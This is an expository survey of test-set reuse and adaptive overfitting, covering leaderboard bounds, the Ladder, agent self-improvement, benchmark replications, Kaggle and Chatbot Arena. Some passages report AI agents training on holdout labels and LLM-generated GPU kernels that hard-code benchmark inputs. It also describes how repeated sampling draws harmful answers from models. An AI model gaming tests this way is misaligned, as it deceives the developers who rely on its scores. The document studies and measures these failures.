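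The improvement is entirely in the constants, but it matters a great deal. For 1,000 queries at tolerance 0.1 and failure probability 0.05, Jung and colleagues' formula for adding Gaussian noise to every answer requires about 270,000 data points, roughly half of what fresh sets require. The two methods need the same amount of data at around 300 queries. The guarantee has no overfitting budget, so it holds even if the analyst designs all 1,000 queries to overfit. Still, needing 270 points per query instead of 530 is a modest saving, and Jung and colleagues concede that the field has had little influence on practice. They point to an approach by Rogers and others, in which the analyst guesses a confidence interval by rule of thumb and a separate procedure certifies it. The certified intervals are often orders of magnitude better than the guaranteed ones.

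### The limit at n²

For a fixed tolerance, √k/α² means that n data points support about n² adaptive queries. The 2014 paper also has an algorithm that can answer almost exponentially many queries by coordinating its answers. But its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points, which is 2^300 for data with 300 yes-or-no attributes.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that some such barrier is unavoidable if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and their existence is the minimal assumption of cryptography. Under that assumption, no efficient program can stay accurate on slightly more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n², which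 matches what adding noise can achieve. Their theorem holds even under a very weak definition of accuracy, in which answers are on a scale from −1 to 1, an error of 0.99 counts as accurate, and only a little over half the answers have to meet that standard.

Both proofs use *fingerprinting codes*, which Boneh and Shaw invented to trace pirated copies. Suppose a film company gives each customer a copy with its own pattern of watermarks. Some customers combine their copies into a pirated one to obscure the pattern, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the pirated copy must carry it too. If the patterns are suitably chosen, the company can trace the pirated copy to at least one of these customers. In the interactive version, the company releases a television series and cancels the subscription of each pirate it identifies, continuing until it has caught them all.

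In the proof, the customers are the members of the population and the pirates are the n data points in the sample. Each query assigns every member a mark of +1 or −1 and asks for the average. The program has access only to the marks of its own sample, so its answers can correlate only with those marks. The analyst keeps a running score of how well the answers match each member's marks, and concludes that anyone whose score passes a threshold is in the sample. Later queries give that member the value zero, so the program has one fewer useful data point. After order n² queries, the analyst has identified the whole sample and the program has no useful data left. Hardt and Ullman needed n³ queries because they used an older kind of code that finds one member at a time and takes about n² queries to find each.

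The analyst encrypts each mark because a query's definition contains all of them, and a program could otherwise compute the population average from the definition. The key to each mark is part of that member's data record, so the program can decrypt only the marks of its own sample. A program that only evaluates queries on its sample, as an ordinary leaderboard does, wouldn't compute the average this way, and Hardt and Ullman's proof for that case needs no cryptographic assumption.

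The analyst in these proofs is hostile and knows the population exactly, but not who is in the sample. A real analyst who knew this much would not need to query the sample. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds against all analysts, but better guarantees may be possible against analysts who know less. The theorem also requires the data to have enough attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes there are only 1,024 kinds of record, and a large sample represents them all. When there are about n² attributes or more, even a program with unlimited computing time fails. Hardt and Ullman give the example of genetic studies with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. The attack, as Steinke and Ullman construct it, also takes around four million times n² queries, or 4 × 10^14 for a sample of 10,000.

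Thresholdout can answer exponentially many queries without contradicting any of this because its guarantee ends when the budget runs out. A hostile analyst can use up a budget of B units in B queries by submitting lookup tables of the training labels, each with a few entries changed. If the labels are coin flips, these tables score nearly 100% on the training set and about 50% on the holdout set. Each one uses a unit of budget, and the program stops answering when none is left. The theorem's square-root bound allows B to grow almost as fast as n², so the same quadratic limit applies to queries that overfit, but not to those that merely confirm the training result.

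## Returning less feedback from the test set

Thresholdout adds noise to its answers to limit what an analyst can learn. A simpler approach gives exact answers but allows so few possible sequences of answers that the analyst can't learn much about individual test cases.

### Counting transcripts

A *transcript* is the whole series of answers that an analyst receives from the test set. Suppose the training data and all random choices unrelated to the test set are already fixed. The final model then depends only on the transcript, so if N transcripts are possible, the analyst can end up with at most N different models. In principle, someone could list these models before drawing the test data, by giving the analyst each transcript in turn and noting the result. The list doesn't depend on the test set, so the union bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, all N scores are within

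$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of population accuracy, including the score of the model the analyst really chose. The number of bits needed to pick out one model from the list, log₂ N, is the *description length*.

With exact scores on 10,000 test cases, the margin after ten adaptive rounds was 6.6 points. If each answer is only yes or no, there are 1,023 models the analyst might test in ten rounds, and the margin falls to 2.3 points.

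But even short answers leave a wide margin after many questions. The majority vote of random guesses used only one bit about each of its 1,000 lists, and the margin after that many yes-or-no answers is 18.7 points. The number of possible transcripts is far smaller if nearly all the answers have to be "no". *SparseValidate*, which Dwork and colleagues published alongside Thresholdout, answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set and stops after a fixed number of yeses. With 1,000 questions and at most ten yeses, there are about 3 × 10^23 transcripts instead of 10^301, and the margin for the final model is 5.4 points. The analyst should therefore ask questions whose answer is usually "no", such as whether a model's holdout score is more than three points below its training score. Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate adds no noise, but it doesn't give the analyst a corrected score when the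 answer is yes.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for contests, which have to publish scores. The organiser chooses a step size η. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than η, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best score, and the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. To rank many entrants, the organiser can run one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, or one for each team if teams don't open several accounts.

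Scores run from 0 to 1, so the published score can improve only about 1/η times. To describe a transcript of k submissions, it is enough to state when each improvement happened and what the new score was, which takes about (1/η) log₂(k/η) bits. A larger step means fewer improvements and a shorter description, but also coarser published scores. The two sources of error balance when η is about (log k / n)^{1/3}, and Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is then at most of order

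$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm. This is consistent with the proofs that no efficient program can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries, because the Ladder keeps only the best score accurate and gives no estimate for the other submissions.

With 10,000 test cases, 1,000 submissions and the most favourable step size, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 16 points at 95% confidence. This bound is larger than the 10-point inflation that the vote causes on an ordinary leaderboard with the same number of submissions. For a million submissions the bound is 19 points, whereas an ordinary leaderboard would by then have revealed every label. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can have an error below order √(log k / n), even when all the submissions are fixed in advance. They leave open the gap between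 this square-root lower bound and their cube-root upper bound.

The Ladder does much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments than their theorem guarantees. They used a version without a fixed step, in which a submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between the two. This amounts to a significance test at about the 0.15 level, which they call a heuristic because the submissions are adaptive and the test doesn't correct for how many there are. They strengthened the voting attack by combining only the submissions that had raised the published score. Even so, the attack inflated the final score no more than choosing the best of the random lists would. In a series of 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight are expected to set a new record, so the attacker learns something useful about very few of them. Blum and Hardt also used this method to recompute the leaderboard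 of the Kaggle photo-quality contest, and the top ten hardly changed.

### An attack on small test sets

In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found a way to get around the significance-test version of the Ladder. They were interested in medical contests, which may have only a few hundred patients and no prospect of collecting more data. In their first attack, which followed Freedman, they fitted a separate regression on each variable, submitted all the regressions, and combined the variables with the best scores. This failed because the Ladder returned the same score for most of the submissions.

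In their second attack, the attacker looks only at the last submission that changed the score. That submission's variable must predict the leaderboard data fairly well, if only by luck. The attacker keeps this variable, submits it paired with each of the others, and again looks for the last change. Each pass adds one more such variable. They simulated this with 120 cases, about a third of them used for the leaderboard, and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. After ten passes, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the published mean squared error was about 0.4. On fresh data it would be about 1, the same as always predicting the average.

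Blum and Hardt's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to losses between 0 and 1, and squared error can exceed 1. Even if the theorem applied, its margin would be too wide to be useful with 40 test cases. The heuristic test was also lenient, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues found much less overfitting when they set the significance level at 0.01 instead of 0.15.

The same paper proposes LadderBoot, which brings back some noise. It publishes the average score over a few bootstrap samples of the leaderboard cases, so that an attacker can't easily see when the best score changes. Averaging over ten samples hid the changes well, but averaging over a thousand was too precise to hide them. An attacker can still average out the noise by submitting the same model many times, so the paper advises organisers to limit submissions or reject duplicates.

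### One bit per model

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the Ladder's answer to a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. Before the search begins, they set limits on the number of queries and the number of improvements, and the search stops when it reaches either limit.

With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the count is easy. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the seventh improvement, the other six can have occurred at any of the remaining 49 queries, so there are C(49, 6), or about 14 million, possible transcripts. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements. On 5,000 test cases the margin is then

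$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 7/0.05)}{2 \times 5{,}000}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

for the first model and, with 14 million inside the logarithm as well, 4.7 points for the seventh. Fifty exact scores would give a margin of 20.5 points by the same method. Both limits must be fixed in advance, since an analyst who set them after seeing the transcript could make the margin look smaller than it is.

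These margins hold for any accuracy. A model's score varies less when its accuracy is far from 50%, so a sharper inequality can give a smaller margin. For a model with 94% accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10, this inequality reduces the final margin from 4.7 points to 2.5.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether such limited feedback slows the search, using AI agents that all ran Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. Each agent repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received feedback from a holdout set it could not open. The eight tasks were predicting incomes from census records, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They ran each task three times with exact scores and three times with one-bit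 feedback. On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well on fresh data as those with exact scores, or slightly better.

The guarantee applies to the five classification tasks, where the sharper margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points. The models' scores on the reused holdout set differed from their scores on fresh data by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the margin. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents didn't need precise scores because they were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a single bit of feedback.

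### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

The same theorem also applies when the limit is on what leaves the search. Bertran and colleagues let an agent search with exact scores for up to several hundred attempts, then had a second agent summarise the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read). A third agent, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from only this summary and the training data. A typical summary gives the kind of network, the number and size of its layers, the learning rate and the batch size, in dense shorthand.

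They tested a summary of every model that had set a new best score during a search. The reproducer matched 38 of these 41 models, and all three failures were in image classification. Without a summary, the reproducer did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information. But the criterion for a match was fairly loose. It allowed a relative difference of 5%, so a reproduced model with 90% accuracy would count as matching an original with 94%.

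The bound from a short prompt applies to the reproduced model, not the original. The number of 32-token prompts is finite, and the reproducer builds one model from each without further access to the holdout set, so the union bound covers every model the reproducer could build. The original model was developed using hundreds of exact scores, and the argument doesn't limit how much it overfit to the holdout set. If the reproduced model does equally well, that is good evidence that the original's strategy was simple, but a developer who wants the guarantee would have to deploy the reproduced model.

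The guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, counting every possible 32-token prompt gives a margin of about 20 points on 5,000 test cases, much wider than the one-bit Ladder's. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no agent would write. A bound that gave more weight to plausible prompts would be tighter, but Bertran and colleagues regard the choice of weights as an open problem.

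They then tried to make the method fail. They told agents to maximise the holdout score by any means, let them read the holdout data and labels, and on several tasks shrank the holdout set or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the holdout data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the holdout score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the score on fresh data. The reproducer, now working from 128-token prompts, could not match any of these 38 models, and it also failed on 6 of the other 64. A failure to reproduce could therefore serve as a warning when no fresh data are available. But an agent that trains directly on the holdout labels is easy to catch, because the reproducer doesn't have those labels to train on. It is less clear whether the test would detect the slower overfitting that comes from seeing only scores, since the agents that saw only scores hardly overfitted.

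Arora and Zhang had proposed a similar measure for human research in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). They imagine describing a model to an expert who knows the field but has slept since the test set's release, and so knows nothing that researchers learned by using it. The shorter the description this expert needs to rebuild the model, the less the model can have overfitted. Human experts can't forget what they have read, but a developer can start a fresh agent with no memory of the search.

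### Agents that improve themselves

Some AI agents propose changes to their own prompts, code or training procedure and keep those that score better on a fixed benchmark. Such an agent may make hundreds of decisions with the same test data, and its developers want to know whether each change was a real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE for determining this. In each round, up to K candidates are compared with the current system, and the agent learns only which candidate, if any, replaced that system.

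REUSE compares each candidate with the current system using a *sign test*, which ignores the tasks where both succeed or both fail. A candidate no better than the current system would win at most half of the remaining tasks on average. Suppose 100 tasks remain and the candidate wins 60. The chance of at least 60 heads in 100 coin flips is 2.8%, so the candidate would pass an ordinary 5% test.

REUSE asks for more, because its 5% chance of error has to cover every comparison that could arise in the whole run. The candidates in round t depend on which earlier rounds led to a replacement and which candidate won each time. If there have been p replacements so far, they could have happened in C(t − 1, p) combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time. REUSE therefore gives each comparison an error allowance of

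$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

These allowances sum to at most 5% over all rounds, histories and candidates. Half of each allowance goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With eight candidates in the first round, a candidate has to win 67 of 100 disagreements. In round 100, after three replacements, it would have to win 89.

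Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public data set for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from features such as elevation and soil. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that trains a classifier. They ran each method 30 times, with 200 rounds per run. They counted a replacement as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 cases that none of the methods had used.

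With 2,000 test cases, the simple method of keeping the candidate with the best score made 75 false replacements, nearly a fifth of its total, whereas REUSE made none. But both methods ended with the same true gain, about 7.0 percentage points. The reused test set overstated the simple method's gain by only 0.43 points, and by 0.15 points with 10,000 cases. Most of the false replacements must have done little harm, or later changes made up for them. The worst one lowered true performance by 0.89 points.

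A simpler correction divided the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons. It also made no false replacements, even though it ignores adaptivity, but its true gain was only 2.35 points with 2,000 test cases. REUSE gained more, seemingly in part because it first screened candidates on a separate development set of 20,000 cases and used the test set sparingly. In a further ten runs with the standard settings, it used the test set only 4.3 times per run on average. When Sun and colleagues made it use the test set in every round, it accepted one change per run, slightly fewer than the simpler correction.

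The final test can still keep out worthless candidates when the screening is poor. With only 500 development cases and a lower bar for passing the screen, REUSE rejected all nine worthless candidates that reached the test set. When Sun and colleagues removed the test, six false replacements got through in ten runs. All these results come from a preprint on one tabular task, where the agent could adjust only a short list of settings. An agent that rewrites its own code has many more ways to overfit.

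Many agent developers return far more feedback than REUSE does. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites another agent's prompts, tools and workflow to improve its software repair. After each round, the model receives a list of which of 50 validation tasks its latest changes fixed or broke. This list can contain up to 50 bits, so after a single round the description-length bound already gives a margin of 62 points on 50 tasks, which is too wide to be useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their validation scores may be too high and report results on 108 newer tasks that played no part in the search. The best version solved 42.3% of them, against 39.2% for the strongest alternative. The margin for one system on 108 tasks is 13 points, although comparing the two systems directly on the same tasks would be more precise.

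### Correcting the reported score or buying fresh data

A developer may care more about how well the whole process of tuning and choosing a model works than about each decision. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimate this with a method called SIREN. After the search, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and split the test items many times, choosing a winner on one part and scoring it on the other. The result estimates how well a winner chosen this way would do on fresh data, for a given tuning budget. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the winner's own score could be too optimistic and could lead a developer to deploy the wrong system. SIREN doesn't limit feedback during the search, but its guarantee assumes a fixed shortlist. It therefore corrects for choosing among the finalists, but not for any earlier use of the same items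 to produce them.

Using fresh data for every decision avoids these restrictions. To test 50 models with a 4.7-point margin, a developer would need about 1,700 new cases per model, or 86,000 in all, compared with 5,000 for the one-bit Ladder. The developer then gets a score for every model, can study each mistake, and can add the used cases to the training data. This may well be worthwhile when labels are cheap, but it is hardly possible for a medical contest with a few hundred patients.

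### Other routes to the test data

Every method that counts transcripts assumes that the analyst learns about the test set only through the answers in the transcript. Suppose the analyst is a language model whose training data included the test items and their labels. When asked for a classifier, it could write out the correct answers before receiving any feedback. Only one transcript is possible at that point, so the one-bit Ladder gives its smallest margin, 2.4 points, even though the score may be wrong by 50 points. The list of possible models should be independent of the test data, but here it depends on them through the analyst's training. SIREN's splits would not help, because the memorised items are on both sides of every split. Fresh data help if they are also new to the language model.

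Bertran and colleagues kept the test cases out of the agents' workspace and, for the image set ImageNet, banned pretrained models. They also argue that their agents had not memorised the answers, because the agents improved gradually and the reproducer did worse when the prompts became very short. But information about the test set could have leaked indirectly, since researchers have spent years finding out which networks do well on CIFAR-10's public test set, and Claude was presumably trained on many of their papers. Bertran and colleagues took both their reused cases and their fresh cases from that test set, so any advantage from those papers would raise both scores without creating a gap between them. They accept that their experiments don't settle the matter and suggest repeating them on data collected after the language model's training ended.

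## How much overfitting benchmarks and leaderboards show

By 2018, researchers had been comparing models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. If overfitting had grown at the square-root rate of the voting attack, a few thousand scores would have inflated the best results by more than ten points. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set to check for such inflation.

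CIFAR-10's creators chose its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails from internet search engines. Recht and colleagues chose about 2,000 more from the same collection. They followed the original labelling instructions and matched how often each keyword, such as "stealth bomber", appeared in the original dataset. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

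All the models did worse on the new test set. Two widely used families of networks, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93% to 85%, and retuning their settings recovered only about 0.6 points. But the ranking hardly changed, and small gains on the old images often became larger ones on the new images. For example, Cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training picture, added 0.12 points to one network's score on the old set and about 1.5 points on the new one.

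### Harder images or overfitted models

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with more models and 10,000 new images for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% |
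| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Such a drop can come from overfitting to the old test set, from a difference between the old and new populations of images, or from chance. Chance accounts for about one point at these sample sizes. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 images went with about 1.69 extra points on the new images, and each extra point on the old ImageNet images went with about 1.11. If the newer models' higher scores had come from fitting quirks of the old test images, those models would have gained little on the new ones.

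A slope above one isn't quite as reassuring as it sounds, because harder images alone could produce it. A model near 100% has less to lose. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this, in which image difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier of skill s then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the new images are harder by a constant amount, the number inside the brackets falls equally for every classifier. For ResNet-110 it fell by 0.47. The same fall would take the best CIFAR-10 model from 98.4% to 95.3% and the random-features model from 85.6% to 72.4%, both within a point of the measured results. So the best model, a recent one with years of other people's test scores behind it, lost no more than a method that predates convolutional networks.

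The match on ImageNet is slightly worse. Based on AlexNet's drop in accuracy, the best model should have scored 73.7%, 1.5 points more than it did. The gap could be a trace of overfitting, or the model of difficulty could just be rough.

Small decisions about labelling can make test images harder. For ImageNet, paid workers viewed grids of 48 candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues drew three new test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed incorrect labels by hand. The sets differed in their average selection rate, the share of workers who selected each picture. Accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set with a rate of 73%, 3.2 points below at 85%, and 2.1 points above at 93%. Changing how strictly the pictures were filtered therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, as much as the whole range among the convolutional networks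 developed after AlexNet. Filtering doesn't fully explain the 11.8-point drop, though, because the original images had a similar selection rate of 71%.

Recht and colleagues also note that every model might have lost about the same number of points to overfitting, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

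### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests have such a second set. Kaggle usually splits the test cases at random into a public part, which determines the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. The gap between the two scores estimates the overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues examined this gap in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

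The closest analysis covered the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In nearly all of them, the submissions' public and private scores were close to equal. The largest contest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 cases in its public test data. A single attacker with that many submissions could inflate a score by about 12 points on a two-class test set of that size, but the contest showed little sign of overfitting, even among its top tenth of submissions. In another large contest, on insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. In a third, on speech recognition, the top submissions scored slightly higher on the private test data.

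Five contests had larger gaps. One did not split its data randomly, and the other four had test sets that were very small or effectively small. One of these four had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

A finer test did show a pattern consistent with mild overfitting. It measured, for each submission, how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Surprisingly large gaps were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submissions. But with around 200,000 test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Many entrants also use the same software libraries, so one unlucky split can affect many similar submissions at once. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey of the platform, likewise found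 that public and private scores generally rise together, with considerable variance.

Overfitting of a point or less can still decide a prize. In 2014 physicists ran a Kaggle contest in which close to 2,000 participants had to pick out simulated particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson. Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020). The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. That score peaked sharply at one setting of the selection threshold, but the team's private score did not. The winner, Gabor Melis, attributed his advantage to careful nested cross-validation, which uses only the training data.

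The scoring rule probably made overfitting easier. It depends only on the collisions an entry selects and rewards selecting few, so the effective sample was much smaller than the test set. The top ten were also so close together that a small error was enough to drop an entry several places. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis because near-ties can change order without any overfitting.

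### Why honest reuse did so little harm

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, by paying attention only to clear improvements. Standard training methods may also produce few really different models. Bertran and colleagues later found that winning strategies fit into a short prompt, which supports the second reason.

Models tend to make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania and colleagues, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent mistakes would have given 62%. By an ordinary union bound, 50,000 test images are enough to estimate the population accuracy of 257,397 models to within one percentage point, if the models are fixed in advance. Taking the similarity into account allows about four times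 as many models. If some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million.

These are counts of possible models, and adaptive choice uses them up quickly because each possible answer can lead to a different next model. Even 100 million covers only two rounds of exact scores on 50,000 images, or 26 rounds of yes-or-no answers. Mania and colleagues prove a theorem for adaptive choice that gives a much stronger guarantee when the possible models fall into a small number of groups with nearly the same mistakes. That condition is plausible for image classifiers but hard to check, since most of the possible models are never built.

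The number of classes also matters. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that inflating accuracy by a given small amount takes at least about m times as many queries with m classes as with two, ignoring logarithmic factors. A random guess among 1,000 classes is rarely right, so its score gives little information about any one label. Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit ImageNet, using the predictions of a standard model with about 75% accuracy to narrow down the likely labels. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries, compared with about 10 for the vote on a two-class test set of the same size. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

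This can't be the whole explanation, however. Forty of the contests in Roelofs and colleagues' survey used AUC, a score that normally applies to two-class problems, and they showed about as much overfitting as the others. Having many classes also gives much less protection when the model is good, because for a typical hard image the model has already narrowed 1,000 classes down to a few.

Another proposal, from *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) by Zrnic and Hardt, concerns the analyst's memory. "Progressive" analysts give recent answers more weight than old ones, and "conservative" analysts do the opposite. If a progressive analyst's memory fades fast enough, the margin of error is about the same as for models fixed in advance.

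Forgetting earlier scores helps because it limits the number of models an analyst could choose. If an analyst chooses each model using only the last three scores on 10,000 test cases, each round has at most about 10^12 possible models, however many rounds came before. After 1,000 rounds the margin is 4.4 points, compared with 68 for an analyst who remembers everything. This doesn't work for a developer who keeps editing the same model, because the model itself carries earlier answers forward even if the developer remembers none of them. The developer who made 1,000 worthless tweaks, for example, needed to remember only the current score.

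Each explanation probably accounts for some of the effect, but none guarantees protection. A team that automates its search can lose this protection entirely, because a program can keep every score and systematically combine weak candidates. The automated searches in Sun and colleagues' test of REUSE did little harm, but the agent could adjust only a short list of settings.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

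On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decided votes. New prompts arrive all the time, so nobody can memorise them in advance, but a company can still choose which of its scores to publish.

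Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested several unnamed variants at once and could withhold all but the best score. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. They traced ten to Google, one to the smaller company Reka and none to academic labs. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

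The paper simulates how much a company gains by publishing its best variant, but gives two inconsistent figures. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and the main text reports about 50 points from twenty. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87 above. A gain of 100 points from ten variants therefore implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while 50 points from twenty implies about 27. The gain depends almost entirely on this spread, so neither figure measures what any company gained.

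Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real Arena, entering the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and a 17-point difference between two copies is unremarkable. Luck alone would then add about 17 points to the best of ten identical models and 22 to the best of 27. Any further gain has to come from variants that voters prefer. Fresh votes after release would remove only the gain from luck. The remaining complaint is that testing many variants is unfair to a company with one entry, which has none to choose from.

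The Arena's operators disputed the study. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and set a public limit, such as three, on how many variants a company can test at once.

### Programs that recognise the benchmark

The reassuring evidence from image classification and Kaggle comes from people who trained models on fixed data and submitted predictions. An automated search that writes code has more options. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model proposes GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The search keeps one program at a time and replaces it whenever a new one scores better on a fixed set of configurations. After the search ends, the researchers score the final program once on a configuration the search never used.

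Some of the resulting programs contained tests such as `if (q == 3329u)`, which check whether an input has the value used in the benchmark. If it does, the program runs highly tuned code. Otherwise it runs code that may be slow or wrong. Nobody told the language model to cheat, but the search kept whatever raised the score, and slow or wrong code in the other branch didn't lower it.

This kind of search is closer to the lookup table of test labels than to choosing among image classifiers. A few configurations make a very small test set, and a program can treat each one as a special case. The explanations that reassured researchers about ImageNet offer little reassurance here, because two programs can behave identically on every measured configuration and still behave completely differently on the next. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) recommends that researchers who use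 such searches on ALE, one of the benchmarks it studied, rescore their programs on private tests.

### Memorised answers and training for the test

A score can also mislead because of *contamination*, which means the model saw test items during training. Suppose a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 76%, because it gets all of the memorised fifth right and 70% of the rest. The six extra points can appear the first time anyone runs the test, without any adaptive selection.

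The older studies provide almost no evidence about contamination because their design mostly excluded it. Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on standard training sets and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images from their new CIFAR-10 test set. Kaggle released the test cases without labels. The web text used to train a language model may include a public benchmark and its answers, and neither study could have shown how much that matters.

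After the Higgs contest ended, the organisers released all 818,238 simulated collisions with their labels and kept none back for checking later claims. Each collision also came with a weight that nearly reveals its label. The documentation warned against using the weight as an input, but some later users did and got extremely good results. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin think that claims well above the winning score of 3.81 are most likely due to overtraining.

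Test items written after a model's training ended expose memorisation but not training for the test task. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Private testing gives companies more of this training data, because a company that runs its own model sees the prompts visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that they received 5.9% of the Arena's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

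The higher win rate would probably hold on new Arena prompts, because the model has become better at answering prompts of that kind. If so, the score is a fair estimate of performance on Arena prompts, but treating it as a measure of general ability is an error. Neither noisy answers nor a reserved test set from the same source would reveal that error. A developer has to test the model on the tasks it will be used for.

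## Users who search for a model's failures

Suppose a developer avoids all of these problems, tests a model on 10,000 fresh inputs from the population it will serve, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of this size would find no failures only 5% of the time. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. But this rate applies to random inputs, and a user who wants the model to fail can keep trying or, worse, use each answer to choose an input more likely to cause a failure.

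### Users who keep trying

If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a user who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000). After 30,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. A model with this failure rate would also pass the developer's test 37% of the time.

Users can get a different answer by asking a language model the same question again, because models normally choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models without using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random,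 it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

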